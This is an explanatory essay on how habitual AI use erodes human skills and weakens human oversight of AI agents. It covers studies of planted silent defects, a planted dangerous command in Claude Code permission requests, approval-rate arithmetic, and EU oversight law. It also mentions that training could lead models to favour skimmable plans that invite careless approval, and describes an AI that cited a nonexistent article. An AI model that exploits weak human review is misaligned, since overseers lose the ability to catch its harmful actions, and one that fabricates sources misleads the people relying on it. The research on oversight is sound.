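In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues measured giving up separately from getting the answer wrong. In their first experiment, Americans recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. A randomly chosen group had a GPT-5-based assistant that already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so skipping suggested that they did not want to try.

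Without the assistant, the AI group solved 57% of the problems and skipped 20%. The control group, which had worked alone throughout, solved 74% and skipped 11%.

By then, however, the groups were no longer comparable. The researchers had excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. Someone who can't do fractions will usually solve fewer than 3 without help, but can reach 3 by copying the assistant's answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 controls (26%) but only 6 of the 191 people with AI (3%). More weak participants therefore stayed in the AI group, which would have lowered its score even if the assistant had done no harm.

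The second experiment fixed this by giving 667 new participants three easy problems before anyone received help. The researchers excluded people based on those problems and the attention check, and lost similar shares of each group (11.7% with AI and 12.9% without). They also gave the controls a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups lost a source of help. This time the AI group solved 71% and the controls 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the controls 7%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

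The second experiment gives the better estimate for fractions, a loss of 6 percentage points instead of 17. The evidence for giving up sooner comes mainly from a third experiment, on reading comprehension. The AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers in any of the experiments, so they had little reason to persist. People whose jobs depend on the result might behave differently.

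It is also doubtful that anyone lost a skill, since fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to erase what people know about fractions. But the controls spent that time practising, and one of the three final problems repeated a practice problem, so they may have done better because they gained something the AI group did not. The final problems came immediately after the practice, so the experiments can't show how long the difference lasts. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework.

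In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used the assistant. These groups solved 65%, 76% and 89% of the final problems respectively. This suggests that the harm falls on people who ask for direct answers, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start. The groups did about equally well on the first three problems, but those were too easy to reveal much.

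Participants who ignored the assistant scored 12 percentage points higher than the controls, although both groups worked alone. Ignoring the assistant would not have made them better at fractions, so presumably the abler or keener participants were more likely to ignore it. If so, less able or less keen participants may have been more likely to ask for answers, which would explain part of the low score among those who asked.

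### Learning with AI

A trial in a Turkish high school provides stronger evidence that how people use AI matters, because the researchers decided which kind of help pupils received. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version set up as a tutor, and practice without AI. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

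KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test. Pupils with an AI tutor that gave hints and withheld the answer solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI, and did as well as them on the test.

Having an AI available during practice was therefore not enough to cause the harm. The tutor did not improve test scores either, although pupils did much better on the practice problems when they used it. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both chatbots were helping pupils learn.

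*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied adults who already had a related skill. The researchers recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions, and everyone could search the web. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

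The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper describes this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 points is about 15% of the total. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. This makes sense, because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of the errors forced people to work out how Trio handles unfinished operations, which the quiz also covered. On average, the AI group learned less and did not finish significantly faster.

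Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the code writing | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
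| Took code from the AI, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

Each pattern included only two to seven people, so the exact scores mean little, and the programmers chose their own approach. Comparing the first and last patterns is still useful for thinking about habit. Both groups asked for code straight away and put it into their program, so they would look alike in a log of how quickly they consulted the AI. They differed in what they did with the answer. If this result holds in larger groups, someone could turn to an AI automatically and still learn a good deal, as long as they then work to understand its answer.

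The people in the second pattern moved towards handing over the work within a single session. This resembles the carry-over in the search-engine experiments.

### Confidence

AI users can also misjudge how much they have learned. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that pupils in the Turkish trial who used AI overestimated their learning, including those with high marks. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study seem to have been more realistic, as those with AI rated their learning lower than those without it did. Some of those with AI later described themselves as lazy or said they had gaps in their understanding.

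In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, one developer said that "sometimes it feels like, without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". The developer may have lost confidence, or may have learned less and judged that accurately. To tell which, researchers would have to test the developer without AI. Overconfidence and lost confidence could also have opposite effects on use. Overconfident pupils see no need to practise, while developers who underestimate themselves may consult the AI for work they could do well alone.

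### Doctors who already had the skill

The most often cited evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors in the study averaged 27.6 years' experience.

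The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

The study had no comparison centre without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower, but they could not adjust for everything. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382,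 so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Allan Tucker mentions major changes to the endoscopy department during the study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also suggests seasonal variation as a possible factor.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. They might have begun to scan the screen less widely because the AI usually marked anything that was there, and kept doing so when it was off. In that case, they could still find adenomas if they searched as they used to. Researchers could test this by asking them to follow their old search routine on days without AI. A skill that had faded should take longer to return than a routine the doctors had merely dropped.

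Whichever explanation is right, the system came on by itself, so these doctors did not have a habit of consulting an AI. The study is more relevant to people whose software gives AI advice automatically, like the loan officer with the green "approve" label.

A newer trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

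| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI period than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

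There are other ways to reconcile the two studies. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the average of about 17 months between the first and last phases, and their improvement could have hidden a loss. The Norwegian measure also ignores polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones that doctors start to miss. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed.

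Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that also has difficulty separating the effect of AI from continued learning. Doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after the system arrived, and those who already found many adenomas improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but three years of ordinary experience could have raised the rates even if AI had hindered the doctors' learning.

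### Which skills pilots keep

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer than doctors have used AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation, and about every two minutes an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight.

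The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, seven missed the point at which they should have broken off the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Three descended below the minimum altitude. All but one pilot made at least one of the navigation errors that the researchers recorded.

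The researchers also introduced faults into the instruments and disabled the warnings. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but five did not check the altimeter against the others or work out what the problem was. All five strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

The pilots took no such test before their years with automation, so the study can't prove that these abilities had declined, but an older experiment supports the idea that they had. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Hand-eye skills survived well if the pilots had learned them thoroughly, but memory for procedures and awareness of the aircraft's position deteriorated.

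Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep these mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). However, a pilot who was distracted that day would also make more errors, whatever his long-term habits.

If the same division applies to AI, that is discouraging, because people mostly consult chatbots for mental work. After a year of pasting emails into a chatbot, the analyst will probably still type quickly and write a polite opening. Tracking a disputed claim across six messages, or noticing that two dates conflict, is more like what the pilots found hard.

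### Does habit matter beyond the amount and manner of use?

None of this evidence establishes that habit itself harms skills. Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Budzyń and colleagues all compared people or periods with and without AI, but did not measure how automatically anyone turned to it. Dahmani and Bohbot's study of GPS use also did not measure how automatically people turned to GPS.

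Habitual use may weaken skills because people get better at a task by attempting it, and the habit makes them turn to the AI before they have tried. In the example of 50 hard and 50 easy tasks, the first user made 55 unaided attempts in January and 20 in June. Most of the junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* said that learning with AI tended to be shallower. Several said they used to learn partly through the mental effort of finding an answer, and that they no longer made that effort.

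But deliberately skipping the attempt would do the same damage. Helen, the tax adviser with a rule of always asking, attempts no more questions alone than Tom, who asks out of habit. If they make the same requests and treat the answers in the same way, they should lose the same amount of practice. On this view, habit affects skills only by making people use the AI more and changing how they use it.

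Habit could still affect skills in two ways. Someone who decides whether to ask must first judge how hard the task is and whether they could do it themselves, which is a little practice in itself. Shen and Tamkin also suggest that the time people spend composing a question may help them understand the task. A person who pastes in the task on sight misses both. Over a year of forty emails a day, those few seconds could add up, but this would need to be tested.

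Deciding also gives people a chance to protect a skill they care about. Helen can notice that she no longer remembers the rules on inheritance and answer the next few questions herself. Under the rule for deliberate use, she can take account of L, the value of lost practice. A question's arrival triggers Tom's habit, so L could become large without changing what he does. Their skills might decline at the same rate at first, and the difference between them would appear only when one of them had a reason to stop.

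Liu and colleagues propose a process that could increase AI use even without habit. If an AI regularly finishes a task in seconds, ten minutes of unaided work starts to feel long. The person then asks the AI again, and the next unaided task feels even longer. Researchers who tracked only rising use and falling skill could not distinguish this process from habit.

### Freed effort and skills that may not be worth keeping

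People who stop practising one skill can use the time to practise another. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without* (2026), a survey of programmers, reports that engineers now read documentation less often and learn fewer programming languages, or learn them more superficially. It suggests that they are instead becoming better at designing software and directing AI agents. This may be a good exchange for many engineers, because AI can now write much of the code that once required detailed knowledge of a language.

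Some skills also lose their value when a machine does the job reliably. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because an AI query or a web search can easily correct syntax errors. If their participants never need Trio again, forgetting it does them no harm. A test that treats every decline in skill as harm would wrongly count losses like this, or like forgetting how to do long division.

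The weak point in this reply is the assumption that people use the freed effort well. Casner and colleagues note that cockpit automation was partly meant to give pilots more time to follow the progress of the flight. But the pilots' minds wandered about 20% of the time when the flight computer handled navigation, compared with 5% when they navigated without it. According to the survey of programmers, it is also unclear what engineers now learn beyond working more effectively with AI. To support the reply, researchers would have to test the new skills as well as the old ones.

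It is also hard to predict which skills people can do without. Any calculator can handle fractions, but Liu and colleagues chose them partly because pupils who struggle with fractions tend to struggle with later mathematics. Other skills matter only occasionally, such as during an outage or when a reviewer has to catch an AI's error. The analyst might reasonably decide to give up summarising routine emails. But she never made that decision, and she now also relies on the AI for the emails from which she used to learn how disputes develop.

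### A study that could separate habit from use

To test whether habit has its own effect on skill, researchers need to measure both in the same people over more than one session. They could follow trainees in a job such as claims handling for a year. Every three months, the trainees would rate how automatically they consult the AI, using a questionnaire item about one specific action. They would also complete a few easy tasks that show how much their decision to consult the AI depends on whether it would help, and take a skills test without AI. Chatbot and document logs would show how often they tried a task before asking the AI and what kind of help they requested.

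The researchers could then fit

S₁ = β₀ + β₁S₀ + β₂A + β₃D + β₄H

Here S₀ is skill at the start of a three-month period and S₁ is skill at the end. A is the number of unaided attempts in between, D is the share of requests for a complete answer, and H is habit strength at the start. If β₄ is close to zero, habit has little or no effect on skill beyond the effects of how much and how people use the AI. The researchers should also fit the equation without A and D. If habit harms skill by reducing unaided attempts, its effect would appear in that version and disappear once A is included.

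Even a clear result could reflect some other difference between people, such as interest in the job. A better design would change habit strength while keeping use the same. Stojanovic and colleagues found that students developed more automatic study habits when they kept to one place and time. Researchers could have two groups of trainees use the AI for 20 similar tasks a day, one group always at the same point in their work, such as when a new claim opens, and the other at varying points. If the first group developed stronger habits and lost more skill despite making the same number of attempts and the same kinds of request, habit would be the likely cause.

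Such a study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment (0.20 standard deviations). Researchers would also have to make sure that people worked without AI when asked to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot, which had stricter instructions. These participants may have done so out of habit or to finish sooner.

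Longer studies may not find more harm than short ones. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that the length of a course with AI made no significant difference to its effect on learning. But course designers usually decide what students do with the AI, so these results may not apply to someone who has used it however they like for a year.

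### Trying first, and practising without AI

If skills weaken because people stop trying the task themselves, the obvious remedy is to try it before asking the AI. The analyst could read each email and briefly note what the sender wants, then compare her note with the chatbot's summary. This would restore the practice and show her how often she needs the summary. It might also weaken the habit, because she would begin to respond to a new email by reading it instead of pasting it into the chatbot.

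The best support for this comes from the Turkish trial, where a tutor that withheld answers prevented most of the harm. The first version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, concludes that pupils tried to use the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" and, when they succeeded, did worse on their own. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, also barred the AI from supplying answers and reports that it could help students manage their own learning.

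Withholding answers does not ensure that pupils attempt a problem, because they can ask for a hint without having tried anything. The programmers who asked the AI only about concepts came closer to trying first. They wrote their own code and fixed their many errors without the AI, and they were the second-fastest group of AI users. To test required attempts directly, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that answers only after they submit an attempt or to the same chatbot without that requirement. The researchers would need to check that the attempts were real, since a person in a hurry could type a few words to get past the requirement.

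Regular practice without AI is the other option, and aviation offers some guidance on how often people need it. Mengelkoch and colleagues concluded that pilots need only occasional practice to keep well-learned hand-eye skills, but more frequent practice to keep mental ones. Casner and colleagues see this difference reflected in the rules for American pilots, who may still fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but may no longer fly by instruments after six months. Those periods can't be converted into a practice schedule for reading emails, but they suggest that an annual refresher would be too rare for the skills that chatbots take over.

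What people practise matters as well. Seven of Casner and colleagues' pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, yet they handled the faults no better than the others. The researchers suspect that the training repeats a few familiar failures. If the analyst sets aside a morning a week to work without the chatbot, she should include unusual claims and long disputes, and not spend it all on confirmation letters she already finds easy.

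## What habitual approval does to human oversight

Practice can keep a person able to spot an AI's errors without ensuring that they look for them. The loan officer with the green "approve" label may still be an excellent judge of loan applications, but if he no longer opens the files, he can't use that skill to catch the AI's errors. His bank can still truthfully report that a human approves every loan, even though he approves them out of habit without checking.

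### How checking fades

Psychologists use the term automation complacency for poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on it and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. The loan officer also has to answer the phone and serve a queue of customers, and the software gives no such visible sign that it needs his attention. Both experts and beginners become complacent, and simple practice does not prevent it.

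Suppose the software's recommendation is wrong for 1 file in 200, and reading a file takes four minutes. At first the officer reads every file. In 199 cases out of 200, he then makes the same click he would have made without reading. The label is a stable cue, the click is easy, and the reward is a closed file, so the conditions for forming a habit are all present.

He also gets little feedback when he stops reading, because a loan that will fail in two years looks the same today as a sound one. If he reads every file and catches every mistake, he sees one mistake per 200 files. If he reads one file in ten, he sees one per 2,000, so the software seems ten times as reliable and he seems to have less reason to check.

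Checking less is sometimes reasonable. If a wrongly approved loan costs the bank £10,000 on average, a 1-in-200 chance of one makes reading a file worth up to £50, far more than the four minutes of the loan officer's time it takes. If the software only sorted applications into queues, and a mistake were equally likely but cost £100, reading would be worth at most 50p and he could reasonably skip it. Complacency is checking less than the stakes justify, so researchers can't diagnose it from a fall in checking alone.

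People who use AI at work describe both sensible and careless ways of approving its output with less checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users for *Looks Fine to Me*. The users said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or the AI had done well so far. Some knew they had stopped checking and considered it a reasonable trade-off, while others noticed only when something went wrong. One said that discovering the AI had cited an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it".

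### Not looking and not knowing

An overseer can miss an error because he didn't look or because he wouldn't have recognised it. A trainee who reads every page of a loan file but can't tell a forged payslip from a real one lacks skill, while an experienced officer who never opens the file isn't paying attention. A bank could tell the two problems apart by announcing that one of the next ten files contains a mistake. The officer should then find it, but the trainee still won't.

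More training in payslips would do little for the officer, whose problem is inattention. The trainee lacks skill, which a reminder to concentrate would do little to fix. Over time, inattention can also lead to a loss of skill, because an officer who stops reading files stops practising.

The main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows both problems in programming. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent, which writes and changes code itself. In two of the tasks, the researchers planted a silent defect in the agent's code, meaning one that passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. They had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the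 defect, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts. The others failed at different points:

| How the attempt ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible fault, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
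| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 14 of the 43 failures, the person had looked for a specific fault, so inattention probably doesn't explain most of those. The other 29 are harder to classify, because a person may rerun the supplied example either because they want to finish or because they can't think of a better test. Skill mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six people were beginners and seven were advanced.

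Participants rarely suspected that they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. An overseer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a solution is correct, but it may be worth paying attention when they report checking less thoroughly than usual.

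Typing activity in the logs may also be a poor guide to whether someone is checking. Participants spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect than on those where they missed it (an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8), and they spent a larger share of that time without typing (62% against 43%). They were probably reading or thinking. But pauses don't prove that someone is checking effectively, since some people hesitated over the chatbot's moon-survival ranking and then accepted it.

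### Why approval rates prove little

An employer who wants to know whether staff still check an AI's work will probably start by counting how often they approve it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful. Three reviewers might then produce these figures:

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 99.0% | 10 of 10 |
| Catches a single harmful request | 99.9% | 1 of 10 |
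| Refuses ten requests at random | 99.0% | 0.1 of 10, on average |

The perfect reviewer and the one who misses nine harmful requests differ by less than a percentage point. The perfect reviewer and the one who refuses at random don't differ at all. In general,

approval rate = 1 − h·d − (1 − h)·f

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of harmful requests the reviewer refuses, and f is the share of harmless requests the reviewer refuses. When h is small, d hardly affects the result. A rising approval rate may mean that the reviewer has stopped looking (d has fallen), or that the AI has improved (h has fallen).

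To measure d, someone has to know which requests are harmful. The practical way is to place known errors among ordinary cases and count how many the reviewer catches. The employer also has to measure f, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every planted error but is useless. The gap between d and f shows how much the reviewer's decision still depends on the request, so it measures the habit of accepting in the same way that sensitivity to benefit measures the habit of consulting.

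### One dangerous command among many

In manual mode, the coding agent Claude Code asks the user's permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these individual requests, but only 61% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many users click reflexively.

As the calculation shows, the 97% approval rate for commands can't by itself establish that users approve out of habit. Most commands are routine, and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Plans also give people more to object to, and users may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way. The lower approval rate for plans does show that users don't agree to everything the agent proposes.

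The planted test is much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more other requests. That 5% is only slightly higher than the 3% of ordinary requests that Claude Code's users turn down, though these were different people doing different work.

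With so many testers, chance could have shifted the 13.6% by only about two points. But the company had an interest in a low figure, because the post defends its decision to stop asking most users for these approvals. The testers also worked in a test environment where no real data was at risk, and a developer looking after her own company's data might catch more. They did know that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, so low stakes may not explain the whole result.

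The fall from 17% to 5% looks like a habit forming within a session, but fatigue would produce the same pattern, and differences between testers might too. Each person saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between people who saw it early and people who saw it late. Unless its timing was random, the group that had already answered 50 requests may have included more people who click quickly.

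A further experiment could separate fatigue from habit. Researchers could give some testers a half-hour break after 50 requests and then show them the dangerous command. If detection returned to its early level, fatigue would be the more likely cause. For other testers, researchers could change the look of the permission box. A new layout would do little to help a tired person, but it should disrupt a habit cued by the old box.

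### From approving to interrupting

Habitual approval would matter less if experienced users oversaw their agents in some other way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier study of Claude Code, suggests that some do. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between instructions), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

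Anthropic argues that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, the number of approvals would be a poor measure of their oversight. Someone who turns approvals off and watches the agent may oversee it better than someone who clicks "yes" a hundred times. Turning approvals off is also a single decision that a person can make for good reasons and later reverse, like the tax adviser Helen's rule of always consulting an AI.

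The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it first appears. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Some of the increase may also come from users who have turned approvals off, because they can no longer object by refusing a step and have to interrupt instead. Suppose a user always objects in 9 turns out of 100. As a beginner, she refuses a request in four of them and interrupts in five. Later, with approvals off, she interrupts in all nine, so her interruptions nearly double even though she objects no more often.

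People also interrupt for reasons other than catching errors. Of the interruptions that Anthropic classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product started new users with manual approval. The study also compares groups with different amounts of experience, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start, as the heaviest users of Microsoft's Copilot were.

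Less intervention is not always a bad sign, because a better agent needs fewer corrections. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The two Anthropic studies are compatible. One found that people seldom catch a dangerous command in a single permission request, and the other found that many experienced users stop relying on such requests. Neither measured how many harmful actions people catch by watching and interrupting. Researchers could find out by planting a harmless but alarming action in a long unattended run and recording whether the user stops it in time. Even a good result might not extend beyond software. People can run code to see if it works, but checking an answer in law or medicine may take as much expertise as producing it.

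### Does overseeing wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take a more pessimistic view in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and users are usually trying to get a job done at the same time, so they approve quickly. Because the agent does the work, users also get less practice at it and become less able to judge the next request. This is a version of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as it does more of the work.

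Mitchell and colleagues suggest that habitual approval may also affect AI systems. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate their models. If developers treat a tired user's approval as a sign of success, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would encourage more careless approval.

Research on complacency and the planted command support the claim that people stop attending to what they approve. It is less certain that they lose the skill to judge it, because the colonoscopy results are mixed. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of AI agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than people with less, but with only 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The effect on training is still a hypothesis.

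Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine's user evaluates what it returns, while an agent's user has to follow a plan as the agent carries it out. This difference does make adaptation harder. But the shift from approving actions to interrupting them may be a form of adaptation, and nobody yet knows how well it works.

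### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the company that provides such a system must enable the people overseeing it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
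- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

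The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses, so Article 14 would probably cover the loan officer's software. It usually would not cover an ordinary coding agent. The duties do not take effect until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

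The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias bears most directly on habitual approval, and it is hard to enforce. A provider could display a notice that people tend to over-rely on AI, and the loan officer could read it, agree with it and click "approve" as before. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, expect some providers to treat such a notice as enough to meet the duty. They argue that it would not be, because Article 14 requires effective oversight.

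It is difficult to prove that oversight was ineffective. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single bad decision rarely demonstrates automation bias, since the officer might have read the file carefully and still been wrong. A court would need to examine many decisions and know what the right ones would have been, which is sometimes disputed. In one of their examples, hiring software selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male candidates. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%, but a human overseer may still judge the selection fair. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement experimentally could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers will require anything so expensive. For now, they expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions and records, including how quickly people made their decisions.

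Planted errors would make part of the duty testable by supplying many decisions with known answers. This works at least where an answer is clearly wrong, such as approving a loan to someone whose stated income doesn't match their payslips. To show that the software causes officers to miss errors, the bank would also need to compare their decisions on the same set of files with and without the label. If they caught 80% of the bad files without it and 40% with it, the label would be responsible for the difference, not poor training or a hard set of files. These tests wouldn't settle disputes about fairness in hiring, where people disagree about the right answer.

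Responsibility is also divided between the provider and the organisation using the system. Article 14 places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, but the bank decides how many files the officer handles and how much time he has. Article 26 requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier read the two articles together and argue that the organisation should also have to address automation bias where it controls the causes.

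Habitual approval could matter under data protection law too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court looked at whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated score, even if a person had formal power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still make automated decisions in this sense. An officer who always follows the green label would be an example.

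### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to have the overseer record a view before seeing the AI's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because it prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It also removes the cue, so the loan officer has to open the file because there is no green label to respond to. He keeps practicing his own judgment, and the bank gets a record of how often he disagreed with the software and how often he then changed his mind.

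Hiding the software's label until the officer records his own view would take up most of the time the software was meant to save. At four minutes a file, 60 files a day take four hours. The bank could hide the label on a random tenth of the files, which would take 24 minutes, but the officer might then read only those. He could also type "approve" as his own view without reading anything. People may also dislike the safeguard, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance.

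Writing down a view before seeing the AI's works better for loan decisions than for coding agents, because nobody can form a view of each command before the agent proposes it. A programmer could instead list at the start which files and systems the task should touch, then compare the agent's actions with that list. This takes a minute and would expose an agent that deletes things in the wrong place, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in how the code handles refunds.

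### Fewer and weightier decisions

If people approve requests without reading them because they get so many, an obvious response is to ask less often. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent act alone within set limits and having people review finished work as a whole. Anthropic likewise advises governments not to require human approval of every action, although it sells agents and so has a commercial reason to oppose such a rule.

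The drawback is that the person never sees the actions that no longer need approval. The share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops is

s × d

where s is the share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer and d is the share of those that the reviewer catches. A reviewer who sees everything and catches 13.6%, like the testers, stops 13.6%. If only half the harmful actions reach her, she has to catch more than 27.2% of them to do better. That seems achievable if she now gets ten requests a day instead of several hundred, and if a larger share of them deserve refusal, because checking would then pay off more often. But if the selection is poor and only one harmful action in ten reaches her, even a perfect reviewer would stop only 10%.

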